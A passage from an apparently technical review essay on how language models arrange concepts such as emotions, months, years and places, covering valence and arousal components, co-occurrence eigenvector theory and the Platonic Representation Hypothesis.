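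The finding that valence is the main difference between emotions is therefore well supported. It holds in models from several developers, in both base and tuned versions, and with both model-written stories and human comments. The layer where it appears is much less consistent.

*Replicating the Geometry* also offers evidence from ordinary text, but this evidence is weaker than it first appears. Hollowell took 723 documents that strongly activated the emotion vectors and measured which vectors' activations rose and fell together from token to token. The resulting table correlated with the table of cosines between the vectors at 0.907. But two vectors that point in nearly the same direction give nearly the same reading on any text. If activations varied equally in every direction, the two tables would match exactly, so much of the 0.907 may not depend on the text being about emotion.

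### Arousal and the second component

In the six Gemma 2 models, the arousal correlation ranged from 0.36 to 0.67. The highest value, in the 27B base model, is almost identical to Claude's. *Replicating the Geometry* still does not count arousal as replicated, because Hollowell required an axis to remain consistent across different sets of emotions and across different depths, and the arousal axis met neither requirement.

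The reason is partly mathematical. In Gemma 2 27B, the second component explains 13.4 percent of the variance and the third 11.6 percent. When two shares are this close, a small change in the set of emotions or the layer can swap the components or mix them. If arousal lies halfway between them, each component alone will correlate with arousal only about 71 percent as strongly as the best combination of the two.

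In Hollowell's sweep of all 46 layers, the second component's correlation with arousal at layer 26 had a magnitude of only 0.41, while the best combination of the second and third components reached 0.71. A study that examined only the second component at that layer would have badly underestimated how well the model separates emotions by arousal. From layer 27 onward, arousal lined up consistently with the second component, and the correlation peaked at 0.74 at layer 38.

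The choice of emotions has a similar effect. When Hollowell recomputed the components using only the 45 rated emotions, arousal moved to the third component in all six models. That component's correlation with the arousal ratings ranged from 0.67 to 0.77. The models still ordered the emotions by arousal, but arousal was no longer the second-largest difference among the emotions. When the emotions were resampled, arousal returned to the second component in only about a quarter to a third of draws.

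The correlation with arousal also varies with the set of ratings used. With the full set of 171 vectors from Gemma 2 27B, the second component correlated with arousal at 0.67 on Russell and Mehrabian's ratings, 0.64 on the NRC lexicon and 0.50 on a third collection. These sets cover different numbers of emotions, so the differences may reflect the choice of words as well as the people who rated them. Results also vary with the stimulus stories. Van der Ben and colleagues found a usable arousal axis with only one of their two story sets.

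Fitting an axis to arousal ratings avoids the ranking problem but can make the result look better than it is. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, no single component in Llama correlated with arousal above 0.54, while the fitted axis reached 0.87 on the 27 emotions. On the 44,728 separately rated words, the same axis reached only 0.23. The study attributes this to arousal depending on the situation, which a word alone doesn't convey; whether "run" is exciting depends on who is running and why. The axis may also have overfitted to the 27 emotions, and the test can't separate the two explanations.

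*Gemotions* is an informal replication posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, not a research paper. It used a compressed version of Gemma 4 31B and 171,000 stories written by one of Google's Gemini models. The first component looked like valence at all eleven layers tested. The second ran from stubborn, vindictive and spiteful to serene, peaceful and nostalgic. The project calls this a "disposition" axis and reports that it is not arousal.

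That label is based on reading the words at each end, since the project gives no correlation with human ratings. The component might still correlate with arousal, because its calm end resembles that of the second component in Claude and Gemma 2, and spite is livelier than serenity. At the layer two-thirds of the way through the model, the second component explained 11.7 percent of the variance and the third explained 10.2 percent, close enough that the two could be mixed as in Gemma 2. The result is therefore weak evidence that Gemma 4 lacks an arousal axis, but it is a reason to measure what the second component tracks in each model.

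### A circle or a filled plane

Two axes don't by themselves make a circumplex. Russell's proposal was that emotions lie around the edge of the plane, leaving the middle mostly empty. Of these studies, *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* makes the most direct case for a circle in language models. It plotted the 27 emotion vectors on the fitted axes, drew the best-fitting circle, and computed a circularity score:

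circularity = mean distance from the centre / standard deviation of those distances

The score is the mean distance of the points from their centre divided by the standard deviation of those distances, so it is infinite for a perfect circle, where every distance is the same. The reported scores are 4.08 for Llama 3.1 8B, 3.13 for Qwen3-8B and 2.76 for Qwen3-14B. For comparison, points spread evenly over a filled disc of radius 1 score about 2.83, since their mean distance from the centre is 2/3 and the standard deviation is about 0.236. By this measure Llama's emotions are somewhat ring-like, while those in Qwen3-14B are no more ring-like than a filled disc. With only 27 points, the score can also vary considerably by chance.

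The study chose the axes so that these same 27 vectors would land close to the model's valence and arousal scores for the emotion words. The fit was close, so the plot mostly reproduces the layout of those scores. If the scores form a ring, the vectors will appear in a ring too. The study notes that its method does not strictly guarantee a circle, because the vectors came from comments and the scores from single words. But fitting the vectors to the scores by regression removes much of that independence. Using human ratings instead of the model's gave similar or better fits, but the same objection applies.

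The results for Claude and Gemma 2 are less circular because neither study used ratings to choose the components. In Hollowell's plot of Gemma 2 27B, outraged and nervous fall at the upper left, excited and playful at the upper right, loving and hopeful at the lower right, and depressed and sullen at the lower left. Russell's scheme would put these emotions in the same quadrants. This match supports the two axes but gives little evidence about whether the middle is empty.

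### Families of emotions

Clusters can show differences between emotions that match on valence and arousal. Anger and fear, for example, are both unpleasant and intense. In Gemma 2 27B, the vectors for afraid and scared had a cosine similarity of 0.987, and those for joyful and happy 0.977. Across the six Gemma 2 models, Hollowell found that seven or eight of an emotion's ten nearest neighbours belonged to its own family.

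The boundaries between families are much less distinct, and shift from one run of k-means to the next. In *Replicating the Geometry*, agreement between 50 runs on Gemma averaged 0.69 out of 1. Some emotions, such as infatuated, embarrassed and bored, regularly changed families. Agreement with the ten families in Claude averaged 0.66, so Gemma's families match Claude's almost as well as one run on Gemma matches another.

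Joy was the most consistent family, with 83 percent of the emotions found there in either model appearing in both, compared with 68 percent for anger and 63 percent for fear. Claude's fear family included emotions that fell under astonishment in Gemma, and its family for despair and shame covered two of Gemma's families. Because the clusters shift so much within Gemma alone, these differences are not good evidence that the two models understand shame or surprise differently.

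### Comparing model families directly

Models can be compared with one another without human ratings. Jeong compared the full pattern of similarities among emotions in five established models: Qwen 2.5 1.5B, SmolLM2 1.7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Jeong gave each model the same short third-person passages and kept the extraction method fixed, because changing it can make patterns from even the same model look unrelated. The correlations between models ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. The highest was between the two generations of Llama, which share a developer and probably a good deal of training text.

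These figures are lower than the 0.99 among Gemma 2 models, but the studies are not directly comparable. Hollowell studied models from one family, averaged over 1,200 stories per emotion and compared the sizes of the similarities. Jeong studied models from different families, used single-token activations from short passages and compared only the rank order of the similarities. The lower correlations may reflect real differences between families, noisier vectors, or both.

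It's also unclear how much of the agreement goes beyond valence. The 21 categories include eight plainly pleasant emotions, such as happy, grateful and proud, and eleven plainly unpleasant ones. Two models that only separated these groups would agree somewhat about which pairs are close and which are distant. A single correlation over all 210 pairs doesn't show whether the models also agree within each group, for instance on whether guilt is closer to sadness or to fear.

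Gemma-3 1B was the exception. Its base version correlated with every other model at only about 0.20. Jeong calls its emotion representation immature and suggests that instruction tuning reorganised it, but the evidence is uncertain. The base model's activations almost all point in nearly the same direction (its anisotropy, which measures this, is 0.997 out of 1). Jeong warns that cosine comparisons become unreliable above 0.95, and the tuned version is still at 0.982. The low correlation could therefore come from the cosine measure as much as from the model. Size alone is an unlikely explanation, because Qwen 2.5 1.5B is only slightly larger and fits the common pattern.

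In the other five families, instruction tuning left the pattern nearly intact. For example, the base and tuned versions of Mistral correlated at 0.985. Hollowell found the same in Gemma 2 with many more emotions. Tuning raised the valence correlation by 0.06 on average and lowered the arousal correlation by 0.08. Both changes were smaller than 0.15, the minimum Hollowell had set in advance for a change to count. The few emotions that moved noticeably were mostly the same at every model size, and regretful, guilty and remorseful were always among those that moved most. Hollowell tested whether tuning affects moral emotions like these more than others and found no clear effect, but the analysis included only seven moral emotions.

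### Three explanations that fit the same correlations

If assistant training doesn't create the common pattern, it must arise earlier. Jeong suggests that a stable pattern across models would point to the training objective, meaning that any network trained to predict text tends to develop it. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that representing a writer's emotions helps a network predict the next word, since a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one. Pleasantness would then be the largest axis because it affects the most predictions.

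Overlapping training text could produce the same correlations. Developers draw on much of the same public web, and two models trained on the same novels and forums may both learn the peculiarities of those texts. The close match between the two Llama generations fits this explanation, but a shared design could also account for it.

A third possibility is that English speakers use emotion words in ways that reflect pleasantness and intensity. Any large sample of English writing would then contain this pattern, so models trained on entirely separate texts would still learn the same arrangement. This would also explain why the arrangement matches human ratings, because the people who rated the words had learned them from the same language.

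Jeong's data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. All twelve models learned to predict text, trained on large bodies of writing that probably overlap, and processed English passages about English emotion words. To distinguish the explanations, researchers would need to change one of these conditions while holding the others fixed, for example by training two models with the same objective on texts with no documents in common.

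## First view: the arrangement comes from word statistics

One explanation is that a concept's position depends on which words appear near its name. Theorists have worked this out in much more detail than the other explanations, deriving the shapes for months, years and places from co-occurrence counts and comparing them with those in trained models. Nobody appears to have done the same for emotions, but the existing derivations show what that would require.

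### From word counts to vectors

Suppose two words each make up one in every thousand words of a text. If writers placed them independently, they would account for one in a million of the word pairs that share a window. If the actual figure is four in a million, the words co-occur four times as often as chance would predict. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of that ratio:

PMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

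In this case it is log 4, or 1.39. It is zero for unrelated words and negative for words that avoid each other.

Two words that never co-occur have a PMI of minus infinity, so any attempt to approximate the whole table spends most of its effort on rare pairs. Theorists therefore use a normalised co-occurrence matrix, which divides the gap between actual and chance co-occurrence by the average of the two:

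M(i, j) = [ P(i, j) − P(i) P(j) ] / ½ [ P(i, j) + P(i) P(j) ]

The entries of M lie between −2 and 2, and the pair above has a value of 1.2. When words co-occur at close to the chance rate, M and PMI are nearly equal. For example, a pair that co-occurs at 1.5 times the chance rate has a value of 0.40 in M and a PMI of 0.41.

Word2vec learns its vectors without building this table. It starts with random vectors and goes through the text, pulling together the vectors of words that occur near each other and pushing apart those of randomly drawn pairs. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that, given enough dimensions, this process would make the dot product of two word vectors (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) match the words' PMI. But real embeddings have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words, so they can only approximate the table, and the 2014 result does not identify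 which approximation they reach.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) solved this problem for a close relative of word2vec in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*. They replaced word2vec's training objective with an approximation that holds when dot products are small, and gave less weight to very frequent pairs, much as word2vec does in practice. Training then minimizes the squared error between the dot products and M, and the best solution uses the eigenvectors of M.

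An eigenvector of M is a list v with one number per word, such that multiplying it by M only rescales it: Mv = λv. The scaling factor λ is the eigenvalue, and it measures how much of the table that pattern accounts for. The learned vector for word i is

w(i) = ( √λ₁ v₁(i), √λ₂ v₂(i), √λ₃ v₃(i), … )

with the largest eigenvalues first, until the dimensions run out. Each principal component of the embeddings is therefore one eigenvector of the co-occurrence matrix. Training also acquires them roughly in this order, because patterns with larger eigenvalues grow faster.

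The proof covers the simplified model, and the solution is unknown for most other ways of weighting word pairs. The link to word2vec is empirical. When the simplified model and word2vec were trained on Wikipedia, their learning curves, components and scores on standard tests were very similar.

### Four seasons

A small invented example shows how a table of counts becomes a shape. Suppose the only words are the four seasons, and M is as follows:

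| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each row contains the same numbers as the row above, shifted one place to the right, because each entry depends only on how far apart two seasons are. A matrix like this is called circulant. It has four eigenvectors:

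| Pattern (winter, spring, summer, autumn) | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.2 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2 |

The constant pattern gives every season the same coordinate, so subtracting the average vector removes it. To turn the two patterns with eigenvalue 0.8 into coordinates, divide each by its length, √2, and multiply by √0.8. This gives 0.63, and the seasons land at

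winter (0.63, 0), spring (0, 0.63), summer (−0.63, 0), autumn (0, −0.63).

These are the corners of a square, in calendar order, even though the table contains only the information that neighbouring seasons co-occur more than opposite ones. The last pattern adds a third coordinate of 0.22 for winter and summer and −0.22 for spring and autumn, which bends the square slightly into a saddle. This third coordinate accounts for 11 percent of the variance, and the two circular components account for 44 percent each.

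The square depends on co-occurrence falling with distance. If writers often contrasted opposite seasons, such as summer and winter, so that these pairs scored 0.6 instead of 0.2, the circular eigenvalues would drop to 0.4 and the ripple eigenvalue would rise to 0.6. The first component would then separate summer and winter from spring and autumn, even though the table would still be circulant.

### Circles for months and open curves for years

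Karkada and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on symmetry, prove the general version. They assume that co-occurrence depends only on distance along some continuum:

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) × C(distance between i and j)

Translation symmetry means that moving two words the same distance along a continuum, such as the months of the year, doesn't change how often they co-occur, after adjusting for how common each word is. For example, January and February should co-occur about as much as June and July.

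For n evenly spaced words on a loop, and embeddings with enough dimensions, the coordinates are sine and cosine waves:

w(i) = √(2/n) × ( √λ₁ cos k₁x, √λ₁ sin k₁x, √λ₂ cos k₂x, √λ₂ sin k₂x, … )

Here x is the word's position around the loop, from −1 to 1. The frequencies are k₁ = π, k₂ = 2π and so on, so the first pair of waves goes around the loop once and the second pair twice. Each λ is a Fourier coefficient, the strength of that wave in M's dependence on distance. When the slowest waves are the strongest, the top two components form a circle.

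In Wikipedia, the co-occurrence of months falls off roughly exponentially with the gap between them, as exp(−distance/σ), where σ sets how quickly. For many evenly spaced words, the variance along a wave with frequency k is then proportional to

2σ / (1 + σ²k²)

If σ is 1, which is half the loop, the once-a-year pair has 3.7 times as much variance as the twice-a-year pair. A two-dimensional plot of the months therefore looks like a circle. The third component, a twice-a-year wave, gives the saddle shape that earlier researchers saw in three-dimensional plots and compared to a Pringle.

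Years don't wrap around, so the ends of the sequence matter. The same exponential rule still produces alternating sine and cosine waves, but their frequencies are no longer whole-number multiples of the first. For the first, third and every other odd-numbered component, k must satisfy

tan k = −σk

With σ = 1, the first two frequencies are about 2.03 and 3.29. The first component runs roughly from early years to late ones, and the second separates the middle of the period from its two ends. Plotted together, the two components form an open, horseshoe-shaped curve, and later components add finer ripples to it. Other researchers had found this curve for historical years in language models.

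A more distinctive prediction is that plotting any two components against each other, not just the top two, should produce Lissajous curves, the looping figures traced by two oscillations at different frequencies. The theory gives the shapes of these curves once the rate of decay has been estimated from the counts. Karkada and colleagues found such curves in Wikipedia embeddings of the years 1700 to 2020, and in embeddings of the 365 calendar dates, with each date treated as a single word.

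The curves for years have kinks at the two world wars. Karkada and colleagues attribute them to the many articles about the wars, which weakly break the symmetry. The kinks support their account because the curves depart from the ideal shape where the counts depart from the ideal pattern.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) analyzed the months in a smaller sample of Wikipedia. The average for each gap between months explained 87 percent of the variation among individual pairs. After a best-fit rotation, the predicted and actual positions in the first four components had a mean cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 with shuffled labels.

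### Maps and linear probes

American states are not evenly spaced, so no simple formula gives their coordinates. Karkada and colleagues instead built a table with an entry for each pair of the 48 contiguous states, which falls exponentially with the distance between their centres, and computed its eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the country, so neighbouring states get similar coordinates. Word embeddings, a text-embedding model and the language model Gemma 2 2B showed similar patterns.

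This smoothness also explains why a simple probe can read dates and places from a model, as Gurnee and Tegmark found. A position along a line is not itself a wave, but a probe can build it by adding waves together, as in a Fourier series. With r components, the squared error for a one-dimensional continuum, as a fraction of the variation in position, is at most about

12 / (π² (r − 1))

Eleven components therefore leave at most 12 percent of the variation unexplained. On a two-dimensional map, halving the error takes roughly four times as many components. The proof assumes that words are evenly spaced on a continuum that wraps around, but the error for the years 1900 to 2020 in Wikipedia embeddings still shrank at about the predicted rate as components were added.

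The comparison with language models is looser. Karkada and colleagues judged the match for months, years and states mostly from plots, and both neural models they used come from Google's Gemma line. They chose the decay rate for the states by eye, though they report that other values change the patterns little. They also left out Gemma's first component for the states, because it mainly separated one-token names from two-token names such as New York. Gemma's activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 were unusually similar because the model processes years digit by digit.

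Even for word embeddings, the theory usually gets the overall size of the components wrong. The simple version assumes M has no negative eigenvalues, but the real table has about as many negative as positive ones. The predicted frequencies and relative sizes still fit well.

### Removing the months from one another's company

If the circle came only from months appearing together, removing those co-occurrences should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues tested this on a Wikipedia table of 25,000 words by setting every entry between two months to the chance level, so that the table contained no direct evidence of which months are close. With 1,000-dimensional embeddings, the months still formed a circle in the right order. The dot products between their vectors even came close to the co-occurrence values that the researchers had erased. (They left "May" out when computing the components, because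 it is also a verb.)

The missing information comes from other words. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite, so December and January appear with similar words. In a much smaller table with only the twelve months and ten seasonal words, the months again formed a circle. When the number words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words, the months came out in the wrong order.

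The researchers chose the seasonal words by their association with the months, which could have made the result look stronger than it is. But randomly chosen words also brought the reconstruction closer to the original as their number increased, though more slowly.

The four seasons show how the repair works. Suppose we add one word for each season: "ski", "blossom", "beach" and "harvest". These words co-occur with the seasons and with one another at the same values as before, 1 for the same season, 0.5 for neighbours and 0.2 for opposites. We then set every entry between two seasons to zero. The three largest eigenvalues are now 3.56 for a constant pattern and 1.29 for each of two circular patterns that run through all eight words.

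An embedding with three dimensions keeps only those patterns. It again places the seasons on a square, but 0.42 from the centre instead of 0.63. The dot products are 0.25 for neighbouring seasons and 0.07 for opposite ones, although the table had zero for both. The embedding has too few dimensions to record the zeros as exceptions, so the dot products for these pairs follow the pattern in the rest of the table.

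This is why the size of the embedding matters. In the idealised theory, an embedding with one dimension per word reproduces every entry, including the erased ones. A smaller embedding has to compress the table, which favours patterns that many words share.

### The time of year as a latent variable

Karkada and colleagues explain the robustness with a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that influences which words appear. Here it is the time of year, t. Each seasonal word has a peak time, and becomes more or less likely as t moves towards or away from it:

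P(word i at time t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − peak of i))

The function g is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. Suppose the time of year is the only thing that links two words. Averaging over all values of t then gives

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) × (1 + K(peak of i − peak of j))

where K measures how much the two words' seasons overlap. If g is a cosine wave of height 0.5, for example, K is a cosine wave of height 0.125. Words with the same peak co-occur 12.5 percent more often than chance, and words half a year apart 12.5 percent less often. Co-occurrence depends only on the distance between peaks, so the model produces translation symmetry without assuming it.

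The model also explains why deleting the entries between months has little effect. The eigenvalues of the seasonal patterns grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the number of deleted entries stays at 144. With enough seasonal words, the deletion is too small to disturb the leading eigenvectors, and standard theorems about perturbed matrices make this precise.

Real words differ in much more than their season. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) had used similar mathematics to explain why king − man + woman lands near queen, even after the word pairs involved are removed. Karkada and colleagues combined the two models, giving each word both a season and several yes-or-no attributes such as male or female. If season and attributes affect co-occurrence independently, they occupy separate components, and the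 circle remains.

The ablation therefore rules out a narrow version of this view, in which months form a circle only if they are mentioned together. It supports a broader version, in which the signal is spread over thousands of words. That version is harder to test by deletion, since a researcher would have to remove nearly every trace of the seasons from the text. It also raises the question central to the second view, which is whether word statistics reflect the world.

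### Trees of concepts

Many concepts form hierarchies rather than lying along a continuum. A bird, for example, is a kind of animal, and an animal is a kind of organism. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) applied the eigenvector approach to such hierarchies. They measured distance by the number of steps between words in WordNet, a database that links specific terms to more general ones. In Wikipedia-style co-occurrence counts, the average value of M fell roughly exponentially with this distance.

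The numbers from the seasons give a different shape when the words form a hierarchy. For bird, fish, tree and flower, the numbers are 1 for a word with itself, 0.5 for two animals or two plants, and 0.2 for an animal with a plant. The pattern that separates animals from plants has an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.1. The patterns that separate bird from fish and tree from flower each have an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The broad division therefore comes before the two finer ones, which are tied.

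Nava and Wyart prove that this holds for larger regular trees, as long as co-occurrence is positive and always falls with distance. The top component reflects how general a term is, and the following ones separate the main branches first, then successively smaller ones. Nava and Wyart report the same order in word embeddings and in Gemma 2B.

Park and colleagues had proposed that language models keep broad and narrow distinctions at right angles because this lets a model change "bird" to "fish" without changing whether the thing is an animal. Nava and Wyart agree that distinctions are often nearly at right angles, but argue that word counts explain this without any such purpose.

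The test is narrower than the title suggests. It uses words that have a single sense and fit into trees with two branches at every fork. The vectors from Gemma are its unembeddings, a fixed table that the model uses to score each possible next token, rather than activations, which depend on context.

### Chords, stars and other symmetries

Storan and colleagues generalised the theory further in October 2026, using symmetry groups. A symmetry group is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as moving every month forward by some number of places. If every transformation in the group leaves M unchanged when applied to both words, the group determines which basic patterns, called irreducible representations, can appear in the embeddings. For months, these patterns are the familiar waves, and the text determines only how large each one is.

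Storan and colleagues add a new example from music. They counted which of the 24 major and minor triads (three-note chords) occurred near each other in 371 chorales by Bach. These chords can be transposed up or down, or inverted, which turns major chords into minor ones and minor chords into major ones. A table forced to give the same value to chord pairs related by transposition or inversion explained 82 percent of the variation in the actual table, using 19 free numbers instead of 300. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much.

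In their leading plane, the chord embeddings formed the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory that places closely related keys side by side. The mean cosine between predicted and actual positions was 0.98. ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, had a similar plane, with a cosine of 0.91. But the ChordBERT prediction used similarities among the model's own activations, at a layer chosen because the pattern was strong there. This result therefore shows that the activations share the symmetry, but not that the symmetry came from the chord counts.

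The last example is the night sky. Other researchers had found that several language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the theory predicts both the sphere and a series of finer patterns on it. These patterns, called spherical harmonics, are the equivalent of faster waves on a circle. Storan and colleagues found them in the expected order in five of seven models.

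They then looked for the sphere in text. In four astronomy guides totalling 131,000 tokens, the mean cosine between predicted and actual positions was 0.55, compared with 0.22 expected from shuffled objects and 0.92 in Mistral Large 2. In simulations, a collection 32 to 64 times as large would be enough to reach 0.92, and a large model could plausibly have been trained on that much text.

The choice of books weakens this result. Storan and colleagues started with 24 books and kept the four in which co-occurrence correlated significantly with closeness in the sky. About one of 24 would pass such a test by luck, so four is more than expected, but the four are not a fair sample of astronomical writing. A general Wikipedia sample 130 times as large showed no correlation. They explain that most uses of these names in that sample have nothing to do with the sky. To get its sphere from word counts,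 a language model would first have to separate the astronomical uses from the others, which simple counts do not do.

### From word embeddings to language models

All of these proofs concern static embeddings, and no theorem shows that a transformer's activations must keep the leading eigenvectors of the co-occurrence matrix. Karkada and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but point out that their predictions match several shapes in a language model, even though it was not built to learn a table of word pairs. They also cite a finding that language models learn pairwise statistics before more complicated ones, so later learning may build on an arrangement that is already there.

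*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the same idea to next-token prediction, the task that language models are trained on. It studies a simplified model in which concepts emerge as principal components of the training text's statistics. This makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to word2vec, but the model leaves out the layers that make a transformer sensitive to context.

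The word "May" shows what those layers can add. In a static embedding, its use as a verb pulls it away from the other months. Karkada and colleagues found the same distortion in every layer of Gemma when they gave the model only the name of a month. When they put the name in a sentence about months of the year, the distortion faded from layer to layer and the circle became more regular. Context seems to remove an ambiguity that the word counts put into the vector, and the result is closer to the shape the theory predicts for unambiguous words. The theory does not explain how the model does this, and Karkada and colleagues leave it as an open problem.

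Storan and colleagues add that most word families may have no such symmetry. Months, chords and stars are favourable cases because the distance between any two of them is known in advance, and the theory predicts the arrangement from that distance. For concepts without an agreed measure of distance, a researcher can still compute eigenvectors from the counts, but cannot derive the shape beforehand.

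### What a derivation for emotions would need

Emotions lie between these cases. Ratings of valence and arousal supply distances, but no published work appears to show that co-occurrence depends on those distances or to derive the emotion plane from it. *Data-Driven Decoding of Russell's Circumplex Model of Affect* (2026), the nearest recent work, measures the plane instead. It used text embeddings to place emotion words on Russell's circle and recovered much of his layout, with happy, delighted, pleased and glad close together. But "tense" came out slightly pleasant and less aroused than in Russell's layout, and "sad" more aroused.

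In Claude, the first emotion component explains much more of the variance than the second. An evenly spaced ring with translation symmetry can't account for this difference, because its two circular components must have equal variance, as they do for the four seasons. So either the emotion words are unevenly spaced, or their co-occurrence falls faster with differences in pleasantness than with differences in intensity.

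The emotions are unevenly spaced. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell found that 93 of the 171 emotions fell on the unpleasant side of Gemma's first component, and traced the imbalance to the word list. Of the 161 emotions with human ratings, 101 would be on that side based on their ratings alone, but only 88 of the 161 were. A derivation of the arrangement would therefore have to use the words' actual positions, as Karkada and colleagues did for the American states.

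Opposites are a more serious difficulty because set phrases such as "love and hate" and "joy and sorrow" may make opposite emotions co-occur more often than their distance would suggest. If this effect were strong enough, the first component would no longer separate pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones. Similarly, the seasons would no longer form a square if summer and winter were contrasted often enough.

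The latent-variable model suggests a possible solution. Pleasantness could be the latent variable for emotions, as the time of year is for months. How often emotion words appear near words such as "funeral" and "picnic" could then reveal a pattern that is obscured when emotion words are compared only with each other. This could also explain why researchers find the plane using stories that never name the emotion. Testing the idea would require counting how often emotion words co-occur with the rest of the vocabulary in a large body of text, computing the components, and checking whether they match those in a model trained on that text.

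## Second view: the arrangement reflects the world the data describe

Co-occurrence counts can explain why the months form a circle, but what happens in the world shapes those counts. Writers mention skiing alongside winter months because people ski in winter. A model that learns its circle of months from such counts may therefore also reflect the seasons, and two models may arrange the months similarly because both learned from descriptions of the same seasons.

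### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gave this explanation its best-known form. It proposes that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a "shared statistical model of reality". "Reality" here means the events that produce the data, and the model describes how likely those events are to occur together. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on a wall. In the analogy, training data are the shadows, and a photograph and its caption are two shadows of the same thing.

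The hypothesis claims that capable networks become alike and that what they come to share is a model of the world. Most of the evidence concerns only the first claim.

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why networks would converge. Each task rules out some ways of representing the data, so a network that performs many tasks has fewer ways left. Larger networks can also get closer to the best solution, if there is one, whereas two small networks may fall short of it in different ways. Finally, a large network could fit the same data in many ways, but training tends to favour simple ones, which leaves less room for networks to differ.

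None of this requires the data to be true. The same pressures would apply to large networks trained only on fantasy novels, which should converge on the world the novels describe. Huh and colleagues connect the data to reality by adding that a network that fits enough data from enough sources will also capture the process that generates the data.

### The evidence in 2024

The original study compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. For each photograph, it counted how many of the ten nearest neighbours in one model were also among the ten nearest in another. Models that did well on more of 19 other image tasks had more neighbours in common with one another. The sample was less varied than its size suggests, since 49 of the models had the same small design and training method and differed only in their training images. Many of those image sets were synthetic, so the weaker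 models may have shared fewer neighbours because their training images were strange.

Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models. The vision models processed 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, and language models of the time, such as BLOOM and LLaMA, processed the captions. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, meaning that an average of 1.6 of a picture's ten nearest neighbours were also among the ten nearest neighbours of its caption. Unrelated models would share about 0.1 neighbours on average, but Huh and colleagues reported the best score over all pairs of layers, which raises the level expected from chance. They left open whether 0.16 indicates weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

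The trend was also very weak when they compared whole arrangements, using CKA, instead of nearest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues later found that after correcting for chance, the trend largely disappeared with CKA but remained with nearest neighbours. However, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that this correction can remove a real trend.

### Why pictures and words could give the same arrangement

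Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world made up of a sequence of separate events. A network has to distinguish pairs of observations made close together in time from random pairs. This is called contrastive learning, and word2vec does much the same with neighbouring words.

Suppose half of the pairs are genuine. If observations a and b occur together four times as often as chance would predict, the odds that a pair of them is genuine are 4 to 1. In general,

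log odds that (a, b) is genuine = PMI(a, b) + constant

where the constant depends on the proportion of genuine pairs and is zero in this example. If the network has to calculate these log odds as the dot product of two vectors, f(a) and f(b), then the best it can do is

f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + constant

Now suppose that a camera and a writer record the same events. Each event produces exactly one picture and one word, and no two events share a picture or a word. The pictures and words are then just different labels for the events, and changing the labels does not change how often the events occur together:

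PMI(picture a, picture b) = PMI(event a, event b) = PMI(word a, word b)

A network trained only on pictures and one trained only on words would therefore learn the same table of dot products, apart from a constant. Subtracting the average vector removes the constant, and the table then determines the arrangement up to rotation and reflection.

The proof covers contrastive learners but not next-token prediction, the task language models are trained on. It also assumes the world is smooth enough for dot products to reproduce the PMI table exactly. Huh and colleagues present the result as one candidate for what networks converge on.

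They tested the idea on colours. They counted how often pixel colours appeared within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and turned the PMI values into a three-dimensional layout. They made two more layouts from language models' vectors for 20 colour words. All three roughly matched a standard map of how similar colours look to people. The comparison relies on plots in which each layout was rotated and scaled to fit, but pixels and words seem to share some structure.

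Karkada and colleagues also use PMI, from which they derive the circle of months. They treat it as a property of sentences, while Huh and colleagues treat it as a property of the events the sentences describe. If every event had exactly one description, the two PMIs would be equal, and no measurement of a language model could show which one the model had learned.

Some critics think this leaves the hypothesis with little content. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align but objects that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations cannot converge on it. Models would then share only the PMI table. Huh and colleagues nearly concede this when they allow an "event" to be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning.

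Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose the attributes of each object as a more concrete target. They extracted a small set of active features for each input and found that these often agreed across models better than the full activations did. Agreement was also higher for common words than for rare ones, as expected if models estimate the same attributes from a limited number of examples.

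### A map of the world in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark made a more specific claim about language models in 2023. They collected the names of places, people, works and news events, ran each name through Llama-2, and trained linear probes to predict its location or date from the activation at its last token. The scores below are R², the share of the variation in true locations or dates that a probe's predictions explained, measured on names held out of training.

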